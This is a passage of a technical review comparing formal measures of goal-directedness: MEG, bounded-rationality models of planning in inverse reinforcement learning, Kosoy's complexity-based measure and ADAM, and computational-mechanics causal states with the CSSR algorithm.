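MEG deals with weak players by fitting β, but that does not remove competence from the score. A mouse that reaches the cheese less often scores lower, whatever the reason. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a paper that shares an author with MEG, criticise earlier measures, MEG among them, for equating goal-directedness with performance. For a known utility function the dependence on average utility bears this out. Their alternative divides the system's improvement over random choice by the best improvement possible for a system with its capabilities:

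**(performance − random performance) / (best performance with these capabilities − random performance)**

A system that does its best therefore scores 1 even if it often fails. The formula needs an independent estimate of the system's capabilities, which is hard to get from behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal.

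Some failures of competence disappear if the observer chooses the inputs well. Suppose the 0.8 mouse always follows its nose, and its nose is right 80 per cent of the time. If the causal model uses the cheese's true position as the decision's input, the mouse scores 0.19 nats. If the model uses the smell instead, the mouse scores 0.69, because it makes the best available choice every time. Changing the input helps when a system has poor information, but not when it has all the facts and fails to draw the right conclusion.

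Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long asked how an observer should model poor reasoning. The Boltzmann model, an alternative to ε-greedy choice, makes an action's probability proportional to exp(β × value). Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from the maximum entropy model that MEG adapts. A Boltzmann agent values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, while a maximum entropy agent balances reward against randomness over the whole history. The two models give the same action probabilities when there is only one decision.

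Neither model represents how hard it is to find the right action. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is easy to find, the agent takes it. When the route is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue star, even though the orange route is not longer than before. In a Boltzmann model, each route has the same value in both cases, so the prediction is also the same. An observer who relies on this model might wrongly conclude that the agent's preference has changed.

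*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) limits how much the modelled agent can plan. The agent searches until it has examined a random number of states, then follows a partial plan to the most promising state it has found. It searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. With the settings used in most of the tests, it examines 38 states per search on average. The agent can make mistakes that look sensible at the time. In one maze, it uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, without noticing that it needed two other keys first. The observer still infers that its goal was the blue gem.

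In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points on ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the search-limited model and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model matched people less well partly because a Boltzmann agent is fairly likely to undo its last move by chance. Its estimate of the goal therefore changed little when the agent turned round, whereas people took this as a sign of a different goal. A later version of the model, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), combines the two approaches by having the agent make Boltzmann choices among actions, using values estimated by a limited search.

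An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which planner is right. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a planner and a utility function reproduce a policy, reversing both reproduces the same policy with almost the same complexity. A failed attempt to get the gem can therefore also be described as a successful attempt to avoid it, made by a planner that pursues the opposite of its utility function. The observer has to assume some competence before inferring a goal, and each of these planners is one way to make that assumption.

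Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred utility function. This is a serious problem for an observer who wants to identify the goal. It matters less for MEG, which measures only how well some goal predicts behaviour, because a wrong utility function can still predict well. A high MEG score is therefore more trustworthy than the goal inferred with it.

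### The agent's budget and the observer's

The 38 states in the search-limited model are the agent's budget, which is the computation the observer assumes the system spends on choosing its actions. This budget is separate from the observer's own, and either can be larger. For example, an observer with a laptop may model a chess engine that searches far more positions than the laptop can.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the observer's side too. To use the Boltzmann model, the observer has to work out the value of actions for every candidate goal before watching anything. With the search-limited model, it only extends a few partial plans as new moves come in. The accuracies below are the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the record, and the times are the observer's average per step:

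| Task | Possible states | Search-limited model | Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 125 | 67%, 2.55 s | 92%, 0.16 s |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | about 10^5 | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | about 10^5 | 91%, 4.15 s | 56%, 63.6 s |
| Attacks on servers, 20 goals | about 10^30 | 87%, 28.0 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

In the largest task, the Boltzmann observer does no better than picking one of the 20 goals at random, because its value calculation has not converged. It would do better with unlimited time, so its low accuracy is due to its limited computing budget and not only to the agent model. The taxi task is small enough for the calculation to finish, and there the Boltzmann model is faster and more accurate late in the record. The comparison somewhat favours the search-limited model, because that model generated all the inefficient paths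 in the test data.

The observer does not need to know the agent's budget in advance. Jacob and colleagues infer it together with the goal, by treating it as another unknown that the observer averages over. This requires the result of the agent's search at every possible budget. Many searches are anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. For these, a single run up to the largest budget also gives the results for all the smaller ones.

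For five artificial agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze, the method predicted the next move correctly 44 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model and 16 per cent for a fixed search of 20 moves. These were ideal conditions, because the observer knew the form of the agents' search. In human chess games the gain was much smaller. A neural network trained to predict people's moves directly was right 42.1 per cent of the time, and adding a search guided by the same network, with inferred budgets, raised this to 44.2 per cent. As expected, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating and with the time allowed for a move. But the goal of winning improved on a good mechanistic predictor by only about two percentage points. The goal-based model would appear far more useful if it were compared with random choice, as in MEG.

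### Variables, environments and a missing budget

MacDermott and colleagues name the choice of variables as a limit of their measure. The vacuity problem returns if the target is the system's own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore reveal little, so the observer has to leave the actions out of the target. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to include, its score is misleadingly low. Coarse variables can have a similar effect, for instance if the model records only whether the mouse got any cheese and the mouse cares how much.

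The score also depends on the situations in which the observer sees the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may then stay in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A utility function that predicts well in one place can fail elsewhere because it was only correlated with the system's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing predictions after deliberate changes to the environment, but leave this to later work.

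To calculate MEG, an observer needs both a record of behaviour and the average utility that other policies would earn. Finding that utility requires running those policies in the environment or having a good model of it. This can be impractical for a system that acts in the world at large, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be intractable in many large problems.

The definition takes the best prediction over all values of β and all utility functions in the class, as if planning required no computation. A computational budget could limit the planner. The observer would then use the values that a search of limited size can find instead of exact soft values, and the score would be how much the best predictions within that limit reduce log loss.

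In a simplified grid, an optimal agent starts nine moves from its goal and has four actions at each step, one of which is best. An observer that can plan the whole route improves on random prediction by 9 ln 4, or 12.5 nats. An observer that watches the same behaviour but can look only three moves ahead has to guess until the agent is three moves from the goal, because before then it sees no difference between the actions. Its improvement is 3 ln 4, or 4.2 nats.

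If the agent could look only three moves ahead, and wandered at random until the goal was within that range, an observer that also looked only three moves ahead would predict it as well as possible. An observer that planned the whole route would do no better, and would do worse if it assumed that the agent had also planned the whole route. So even an observer with a large computational budget has to estimate the agent's budget.

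Finding the utility function also requires computation. In CliffWorld, the network scored 34.3 nats for the one-square goal, while the environment's own rewards scored 37.8. A network of that size should be able to represent those rewards, so a complete search would have found a score of at least 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the algorithm's result as a lower bound. How close it comes to the true score depends partly on how long the observer trains the network.

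Random prediction requires no planning, and extra computation does not improve it. A larger budget therefore cannot lower a MEG-style score, provided the observer can always fall back on a planner that needs less computation. With a mechanistic baseline, such as a network that predicts chess moves, extra computation could improve both the baseline's predictions and the goal-based ones.

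## Goal-directedness as behaviour more complex than its goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed comparing the complexity of a system's goal with the minimum complexity a policy needs to achieve that goal as well as the system does. The system is goal-directed if the policy has to be much more complex than the goal. This measure does not depend on prediction, but computing power still matters because the measure counts computation as part of complexity.

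### Short descriptions are not enough

An earlier idea was that goal-directed policies are the ones with short descriptions. In a maze with 1,000 squares and four possible moves, a policy that assigns an arbitrary move to each square takes 2,000 bits to write down. In a maze of 10,000 squares, such a policy takes 20,000 bits, but "Go to the exit" stays the same length.

But a policy of always taking action A has an even shorter description, and few people would call it goal-directed. The system does nothing to make sure it can keep taking action A, even if one calls that its goal. Some proponents of the idea suggested excluding goals that concern only the system's own outputs. Kosoy instead requires complex behaviour as well as a simple goal. Always taking action A is about as simple as any goal that could explain it, so it fails the test.

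Kolmogorov complexity seems unable to express this requirement. A program can consist of a utility function, the agent's beliefs about its environment and an instruction to find the policy with the highest expected utility. The optimal policy's complexity therefore exceeds that of the goal and beliefs together by at most the length of that instruction.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how much computation a program needs. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code train a chess network with a billion one-byte parameters, and a test for checkmate takes 100 bytes. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, even if training takes a year. A program that searches every line of play to the end is much shorter, though nobody could run it. Kosoy therefore added computation to the measure of complexity.

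### Putting a price on computation

Kosoy represents a policy as a machine with a finite memory. At each step, a circuit of logic gates takes the latest observation and the memory, and produces an action and a new memory. A separate program writes out the circuit before the machine starts. If the circuit is a trained neural network, this program is the training code. Five quantities then describe the policy:

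| Quantity | Definition | For a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits in the program | Length of the training code |
| Precomputation time | Steps the program runs for | Training time |
| Precomputation space | Memory the program uses | Training memory |
| Computation time | Number of gates in the circuit | Operations per action |
| Computation space | Circuit depth or bits of memory kept between steps, whichever is larger | Layers or stored activity |

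The complexity *C* is the description length plus a weighted sum of the other four, with the two times replaced by their logarithms. The weights set how much each resource counts towards *C*, and some can be zero.

Taking the logarithm of running time makes searching for information comparable to storing it. A policy that has to open a lock with a 20-bit combination can store the combination in its program, adding 20 bits to its length, or try all 2^20 possibilities, about a million. The base-2 logarithm of a million steps is about 20, so if the logarithm has a weight of one, both methods add about the same amount of complexity. Space needs no logarithm, because a machine with *s* bits of memory can run for at most about 2^*s* steps before it stops or repeats itself. Bits of memory are therefore already on the same scale as the logarithm of time.

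On this scale, computation adds very little to the complexity compared with code. If computation has a weight of one, a training run of 10^25 operations adds 83 bits, about as much as ten extra bytes in the program.

### The definition

Let π be the system's policy. It has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a prior ζ and a utility function *U* such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

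**C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g**

The prior ζ represents the agent's beliefs about its environment, and both expected utilities are calculated under it. *C*(*U*) is the complexity of the goal, including the computation needed to evaluate it. The default prior ζ₀ covers all environments that a finite machine can simulate and gives each a weight proportional to 2^−*C*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from this default. It is infinite if the agent rules out anything that has positive probability under the default prior. The number *g* is the complexity that remains after subtracting the terms for the goal and beliefs.

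For illustration, take a board game and set the price of time to one and the price of space to zero. Suppose the simplest policy that matches a strong player has a 500-bit program, which runs for 2^60 steps and writes a circuit of 2^40 gates. Its complexity is 500 + 60 + 40 = 600. The goal of winning has a complexity of 120, and the agent's beliefs about the rules add 5. These invented numbers give the first row below, and the other rows vary the player or the goal:

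| Player and proposed goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Goal | Beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player, winning | 600 | 120 | 5 | 475 |
| Weak player, winning | 150 | 120 | 5 | 25 |
| Strong player, making exactly its own moves | 600 | 605 | 0 | −5 |
| Player that always makes the same move, making that move | 20 | 25 | 0 | −5 |

A player's score is the largest difference that any goal and prior can give, so the strong player scores at least 475. This holds even if its own program is a table of a million entries, because the definition uses the simplest policy that does as well. Two programs that play noughts and crosses identically also get the same score, even if one searches ahead and the other looks up its moves. The score does not reflect the fact that only the second would fail if the winning condition changed.

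The weak player scores far less than the strong one because the measure, like MEG, combines having a goal with being good at achieving it. The two measures differ for a system that consistently fails. The mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum MEG score for the goal of reaching it. Kosoy's definition gives the mouse no credit for that goal, because every policy, even the simplest, does at least as well at reaching the cheese. The definition therefore assumes competence, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer cannot derive from behaviour.

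### Contrived goals and contrived beliefs

A reader of the proposal raised the vacuity problem, because a short piece of code can turn any deterministic policy into a reward function that the policy optimises. Kosoy answered that this reward function contains the policy, so it is about as complex as the policy. The difference between their complexities is therefore almost zero.

The reader pointed out that the conversion also works in reverse, so any way of shortening the contrived reward function also shortens the policy. The reader asked how a policy could then ever be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this limit applies only to the contrived function. For another goal, such as winning, the policy can be far more complex than the utility function, because checking who has won takes much less work than finding good moves. The definition uses the goal with the largest difference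 in complexity, so including the contrived goal cannot lower the measured goal-directedness.

Contrived beliefs are a more serious problem. An agent might believe that any departure from its actual behaviour leads to disaster, which would make that behaviour optimal under a very simple goal. Kosoy intended the divergence term to prevent this, but it appears too weak because it measures how much weight the prior moves away from the default, but not the complexity of the environment that receives the weight.

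Suppose a policy moves left or right 1,000 times in a sequence set by coin tosses. Let the prior keep a quarter of its weight on ζ₀ and give the rest to an environment where a green light comes on only after that exact sequence. The divergence is then at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the goal of seeing a green light is also simple. But any policy that does as well has to reproduce the sequence, which almost certainly takes about 1,000 bits. The coin-toss policy would therefore score not far below 1,000, unless some further rule excludes such priors. Adding the full description length of the beliefs would solve the problem, since that description would have to contain the sequence.

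### The version without limits on computation

Kosoy first thought that the definition had to include limits on computation, but later corrected this. The argument that an optimal policy is only one instruction longer than its goal and beliefs assumes that a program can calculate what those beliefs imply. That assumption is false for the Solomonoff prior, a weighted mixture of all programs that might be generating the agent's observations, with more weight on shorter programs. Each program in the mixture can run on a computer, but no algorithm can calculate the mixture exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever produce its next output.

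An agent that maximises expected utility under this prior is called AIXI, after a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No program follows its policy exactly. There are only finitely many programs up to any given length, so some longer program does better than all of them. Matching a good enough policy can therefore require an arbitrarily long program, even with unlimited time.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, turned this version into the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM:

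**g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]**

Here *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, and *M* is a universal machine, which can run any program. Each choice of *M* gives a different Solomonoff prior, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. The minimum covers all policies that do at least as well as π under that prior. *K*(*U*, *M*) is the length of the shortest joint description of the goal and the machine, so a belief tailored to 1,000 coin tosses now adds about 1,000 bits to it.

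AIXI's score is infinite. A computable policy scores at most about its own Kolmogorov complexity, and Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of those bits that contribute to agency. A policy that always takes action A has very low complexity, so it scores close to zero. Computable policies can also have arbitrarily high scores, with almost every bit contributing to agency.

A reader discussing the article argued that some very capable agents would have low scores. Suppose a general search method takes 1,000 bits to describe, a goal takes 200, and the rule for when to stop searching takes 20. Twenty bits can specify an enormous running time with a fast-growing function. The agent may pursue the goal extremely well, but its description is only 1,220 bits, so its score for that goal is at most 1,020. The same limit applies to any other system that this search could match.

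Kosoy accepted the point and expects the unlimited version to be only a toy model. A more realistic model would include computation, as the earlier measure *C* does, but the weights on computation would have to be high. With a weight of one, an impossible search of 2^150 steps adds only 150 bits, so the search could still be simpler than any policy that someone could actually run.

Kosoy would eventually like to base the measure on a "frugal universal prior". Such a prior would be rich enough to describe the real world, but good policies for the environments it covers would still be feasible to find. Constructing such a prior is an open problem, and Kosoy doubts that simply limiting the resources of ordinary programs would work well. A later review of the agenda lists progress in several other areas but none on ADAM.

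### The comparison with Legg and Hutter

ADAM is partly a response to an older measure of intelligence for arbitrary machines. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would apply to humans, animals and computer programs without favouring particular senses, environments or goals. Their measure is essentially a policy's expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

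Kosoy objects that this measure treats reward as one of the agent's inputs, so it can't measure how well a system pursues some other goal. The score also depends on which universal machine defines the prior. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but there is no similar limit on how much it changes this score.

The dependence can be extreme. Someone could design a universal machine on which the shortest program describes a world where any action except A leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior has good reason to take action A every time, so it never gets evidence that the other actions are safe. AIXI on this machine can therefore behave like the simple policy from the start of the section, which then gets the highest score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such choices of machine can make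 AIXI misbehave drastically, and conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The conclusion is notable because Hutter helped create both AIXI and the measure.

ADAM limits the problem by treating the machine as part of the agent's beliefs. The maximum is taken over every universal machine, and using a strange one makes the explanation longer. The reference machine affects only the description lengths, so changing it shifts the score by at most a constant. An agent that always takes action A still scores low because its behaviour has a short description.

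As with Kolmogorov complexity, the constant can be large. A different reference machine could give the strong player in the illustration a score of 200 or 800 instead of 475. Invariance is informative only when scores are much larger than the constant. An infinite score stays infinite on every machine.

### Conjectures about chance and about goals

Kosoy conjectures that chance rarely produces goal-directedness, because the average score of randomly generated policies is at most about the complexity of the process that generates them. For coin tosses, that complexity is close to zero, even though filling a table of actions with coin tosses almost always gives a policy with high Kolmogorov complexity, and so a high upper limit on its score. The green-light example suggests that the conjecture fails for the first definition, which may give long random lists high scores.

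Another open question is how finely the scores can distinguish between agents. Kosoy asks for a slowly growing function *f* such that, for every *n*, some policy scores between *n* and *f*(*n*). For machines with *n* memory states, the score is at most on the order of *n* log *n*, since that many bits are enough to describe the machine. Nobody has shown whether any such machines come close to this limit.

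The most ambitious conjecture is that a sufficiently goal-directed agent has a well-defined goal. In its first form, the conjecture was that if two combinations of goal and beliefs both give the same policy a high enough score, the best policy for the second combination is also nearly the best for the first. Kosoy presented the conjecture as an alternative to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, but later thought that the formal statement was false and that another version might hold.

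The 2023 version concerns policies with infinite scores and assumes that the observer already knows the agent's prior. If AIXI would follow the same policy for two computable utility functions, then according to the conjecture the functions are locally equivalent, meaning that near any history, one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

This version is false too. If someone sets to zero the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes, the agent still has no reason to take that action, so its policy stays optimal. Kosoy agreed and suggested several repairs, including allowing only utility functions that depend on observations alone.

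A reader then found a problem with that repair. Suppose a light starts green and stays green for *k* steps, and two utility functions assign this the values 1 − 2^−*k* and 1 − 3^−*k*. Both favour keeping the light green, and under some priors the same constant action is optimal for both. With each green step, however, the first function's distance from 1 falls by half and the second's by two thirds, so no single multiplier relates them. Always taking one action is simple and therefore has a low score, so this example does not refute the repaired conjecture for infinite scores.

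Kosoy hopes to build an AI that pursues a person's goals more effectively than the person can. This does not always require knowing the person's exact utility function, because two utility functions that recommend the same actions may serve equally well. If the agent is imperfect, however, errors in its inferred goal could outweigh the benefit of the AI's greater ability to pursue that goal.

### Producing behaviour and predicting it

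Kosoy has described the definition as a possible formalisation of the intentional stance. Like the predictive measures, it uses the idea that a short goal can account for complicated behaviour, but the scores can differ widely. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the maximum score in MacDermott and colleagues' measure and close to zero in Kosoy's. Kosoy's score is low because the policy "go to the side with the cheese" is hardly more complex than the goal of getting the cheese.

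The two approaches also treat the difficulty of planning in opposite ways. Because good moves in Go are hard to find, a weak observer's predictive advantage shrinks, but a Go program's score in Kosoy's measure rises. The score rises because any policy that plays as well must contain the necessary knowledge or do the necessary computation. Weak and strong observers must therefore assign the same score once they agree on the weights for program length and computation, the reference machine, and what counts as the system's inputs and outputs.

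Removing the observer also makes the score harder to obtain. A predictive measure can start from a record of what the system did, while Kosoy's measure requires the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise. It also requires finding the simplest policy that does as well. Kosoy leaves open how much computation it takes to find the score.

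## Computational mechanics: structure as a property of the process

Kosoy's measure removes the observer by scoring a whole policy. Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues have developed since 1989, instead characterizes the best possible predictor of a process, which depends only on the process. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) aimed to find the patterns intrinsic to a process without assuming anything about its structure in advance. If this works, a system has a definite structure that any observer with enough data and computation should find, and one can then ask whether a goal adds anything to it.

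### Causal states

A process here is an endless sequence of symbols in which every finite string has a definite probability. The process is stationary, meaning that these probabilities stay the same over time. An observer who knows the entire past can give a probability to each possible future. Many different pasts lead to the same probabilities, so the differences between them are useless for prediction. A causal state is the set of all pasts that give one particular distribution over futures:

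**past and past′ share a causal state if P(future | past) = P(future | past′)**

The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. An observer who has worked out the state can therefore discard the past symbols and update the state as new ones arrive. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the epsilon-machine of the process.

Repeated tosses of a coin have one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two. The Even Process, a standard test case in which 1s come only in blocks of even length, also has two. In the first state, which follows a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the second, which follows the first 1 of a pair, the next symbol is always 1. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to identify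 the state, because if they are all 1s, the run may have started earlier and its length could be odd or even.

The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of time the process spends in each state. It is the average number of bits an observer needs to record the current state. Statistical complexity is 0 for the coin, 1 bit for the alternating sequence, and 0.92 bits for the Even Process, which spends two thirds of its time in one state. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, is highest for random sequences such as the coin tosses. Shalizi and Crutchfield regard the coin's value of zero as a merit because they consider randomness and structure separate properties.

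The observer still has to choose what to record. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes causal states as the coarsest grouping that keeps all the available information about the chosen observables. Two observers who measure different things about a robot are studying different processes and may correctly find different causal states.

### A thermostat with two causal states

Systems with goals usually respond to inputs, so describing them requires their inputs as well as their outputs. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) group joint pasts, which include both inputs and outputs, into causal states. Two joint pasts share a causal state if they give the same distribution over future outputs for every sequence of future inputs. The resulting machine, the epsilon-transducer, reproduces the system's policy exactly.

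One of their examples shows why the observer needs the records of both inputs and outputs. A device alternates between copying its input bit and flipping it. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, the outputs look like fair coin tosses too, so an observer who sees only the outputs can't predict them better than chance. An observer who sees both can check whether the last input and output matched. If they did, the device just copied and will flip the next input, so the observer can predict the next output with certainty once that input arrives.

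Now take a thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 °C, turns it off above 22 °C, and leaves it as it is in between. The temperature reading is the input (cold, middle or hot), and the heating is the output:

| Heating so far | Cold reading | Middle reading | Hot reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Off |
| Off | On | Off | Off |

This thermostat has two causal states. A middle reading leads to different outputs depending on whether the heating was on or off, so pasts that end with the heating on cannot share a state with pasts that end with it off. Nothing else about the past matters, because the last output and the coming readings determine all later outputs. An observer who recorded only the temperature would have to look back to the last reading outside the middle range to find the thermostat's state, and that reading may be far in the past. A thermostat with a single switching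 temperature has only one causal state, because the current reading alone determines its output.

"Heating on" and "heating off" are sets of pasts, and neither is defined in terms of a goal. The table already gives every output that follows from each state, so predicting the output doesn't require assuming that the thermostat wants to keep the room comfortable.

The statistical complexity of a transducer depends on its inputs. The thermostat's complexity is 1 bit if the heating is on half the time, 0.47 bits if it is on a tenth of the time, and zero if the room never warms up. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the maximum over all input processes, which is 1 bit for the thermostat. To find this maximum, an observer has to know how the system would respond to inputs it may never receive in normal use.

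### Why a goal cannot improve accuracy

Let *p* be the true distribution of the next output given the past, and *q* the distribution that some model predicts from the same past. The model's average log loss splits into two parts:

**average log loss = H(output | past) + average of D(p ‖ q)**

H is the entropy that remains when the observer knows the whole past. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so no model can have an average loss below H. Causal states reach this minimum because all the pasts in a state have the same *p*, and the epsilon-machine predicts that distribution. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that, for futures of any length, no other way of grouping pasts leaves less uncertainty. The same argument works for processes with inputs if both models also receive the inputs.

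A goal-based model that uses the same past as the epsilon-machine can at best equal its log loss. For MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, modelling the goal reduces the loss from 0.69 nats to 0.50. A loss of 0.50 nats is the entropy of an 80–20 choice, so the goal gives no improvement over an epsilon-transducer with a single causal state that predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

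A goal-based model can predict the thermostat less accurately than the transducer does. Suppose the model assumes that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room between 18 and 22 °C, and that either setting is acceptable for now at a middle reading. If the model divides probability equally between the two settings, as Orseau and colleagues do for equally good actions, it loses 1 bit at every middle reading, while the transducer loses nothing. Adding the goal of avoiding needless switching fixes the predictions, but the model must then store whether the heating is on, so it has the same two states as the transducer.

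The result holds on average, so a worse model can still predict better by luck on a short record. It also assumes that neither model has outside information. An observer who overheard a robot's owner tell it where to go could predict its behavior better than the causal states of a process that leaves out the instruction. If the instruction is included as an input, the epsilon-transducer can use it too, and the observer no longer has that advantage.

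A more important assumption is that the observer already knows the true probabilities. While both models are still learning, the goal-based one may predict better because it starts with more relevant assumptions. This explains part of the agent's lead in the gridworld experiment of Orseau and colleagues, where the agent mixture started with far more knowledge of the grid than the device mixture. Such a lead is evidence about how much data the observer needs, but it does not show that a goal predicts better than the best mechanistic model.

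### What a goal can still save

If the goal-based model cannot win on accuracy, its advantage has to come from memory, description length or computation.

A goal-based model of this kind can use less memory than the epsilon-machine only if it predicts less accurately. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that among all groupings of pasts that predict as well as the causal states, the causal states have the lowest entropy. Their proof shows that each state of an equally accurate rival lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts of probability zero. If the goal-based model predicts perfectly, its memory therefore determines the causal state and must hold at least as much information as the epsilon-machine's.

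Two processes can have the same statistical complexity but very different description lengths. Suppose one process endlessly repeats a fixed list of 1,000 coin tosses and another endlessly repeats 999 zeros followed by a one. Each has 1,000 equally common causal states, so each has a statistical complexity of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. But the first process's epsilon-machine takes about 1,000 bits to write down, while the second's can be described in one short sentence.

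AlphaGo's policy network is a more extreme case. Without search, its move depends only on the current position, so if the position is the input, the network has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero, just like the simplest thermostat. Almost everything interesting about the network is in the rule for that single state, which gives move probabilities for an astronomical number of positions. Attributing a goal to the network can shorten the description of this rule but doesn't change the number of states.

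Over a long record, the saving in description length competes with any loss of accuracy. Suppose the goal-based model is *d* bits shorter than an epsilon-machine written out as a table, but loses δ more bits per step. After *n* steps its advantage in total code length is, on average,

**d − nδ**

so it is ahead only for the first *d*/δ steps. For the thermostat, *d* is a few bits at most, and the model that ignores switching falls behind within a handful of middle readings. With a saving of a billion bits and a loss of 0.01 bits per move, a model of a Go program would stay ahead for 100 billion moves. A goal-based model with perfect accuracy keeps its whole advantage forever. All this assumes that the baseline is a table and not any program within the budget.

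Either table lookup or planning can be the faster way to predict a process. An observer using an epsilon-machine with a few states can predict by looking up an entry in a table, which is much faster than planning. For a Go program, the table would be too large to store, so the observer would have to compute each entry when it was needed, and planning towards a win may be the fastest way to do that. Statistical complexity does not include this computation or the computation needed to find the epsilon-machine. Epiplexity, a more recent measure, is defined with an explicit limit on the observer's running time.

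### Reconstructing causal states from data

An observer normally has a finite record rather than exact probabilities. Shalizi and Shalizi's *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* describes an algorithm for this case, causal-state splitting reconstruction (CSSR). It starts with the simplest hypothesis, that the process has one state and the past is irrelevant, and adds states only when the data require them.

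The algorithm first counts how often each short string occurs. It then extends the histories in each state one symbol further into the past and checks whether the extra symbol changes the distribution of the next symbol. A statistical test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, decides whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If not, the longer history stays in the same state. Otherwise, the algorithm moves it to another state with a matching distribution, or creates a new state if none matches. This continues up to a maximum history length set by the user.

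Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield work through an example in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* (2002), with 10,000 symbols from the Even Process, histories of up to three symbols and a significance level of 0.01. The main frequencies are:

| Most recent symbols | How often a 1 comes next |
|---|---|
| Any | 0.669 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.752 |
| 01 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.671 |
| 011 | 0.508 |
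| 111 | 0.751 |

The histories 0 and 1 both differ from the overall frequency, so each gets its own state. The history 01 is always followed by a 1, which matches no existing state, so it gets a new one. The history 011 ends with a completed pair, and its frequency of 0.508 matches the state for 0, so it joins that state. We can't tell from a history of only 1s whether a pair is complete. Such histories end up in two provisional states, which the algorithm deletes because the process can never return to them after its first 0. Of the two remaining states, one emits 0 with an estimated probability of 0.497 and 1 with 0.503, and the other always emits 1.

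The final stage splits any state in which the same symbol would lead different histories to different next states. In this example, no state needed splitting. The stage matters because the tests cover only the next symbol, while causal states have to predict the whole future. Shalizi and Shalizi rely on an earlier result that states predict the entire future as well as possible if they predict the next symbol as well as the whole past does, and if the current state and next symbol always determine the next state.

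With enough data, the probability that CSSR puts any history in the wrong state goes to zero, provided that there are finitely many causal states and that the maximum history length is sufficient. With little data it often fails. Shalizi and Shalizi measured the error as the distance between the true and predicted distributions over strings of ten symbols, on a scale from 0 to 2. These are averages over repeated trials:

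| Length of record | Error, Even Process | States found (true number 2) | Error, seven-state process | States found (true number 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 2.2 | 0.21 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 7.2 |

The significance level controls how readily the algorithm creates states. If an observer tests all 2,046 binary histories of one to ten symbols on a fair coin at a level of 0.01, about 20 will appear to differ by chance, and the algorithm may create states for some of them that the process does not have. A stricter level reduces these errors but makes real differences easier to miss in a short record. The choice stops mattering only as the record becomes very long.

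The maximum history length is harder to set. If it is too short, the algorithm cannot find the true states however much data it has. A process that repeats every 50 symbols needs histories of 50. If it is too long, most histories occur too rarely for reliable estimates. For a record of *N* symbols from an alphabet of *k*, a safe limit is a little below log *N* / log *k*, which allows histories of 13 for 10,000 binary symbols. In the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, there are 24 combinations of what the system sees and does, so a record of the same length safely supports histories of only two steps, far too short to capture a goal that becomes apparent over a twenty-step route.

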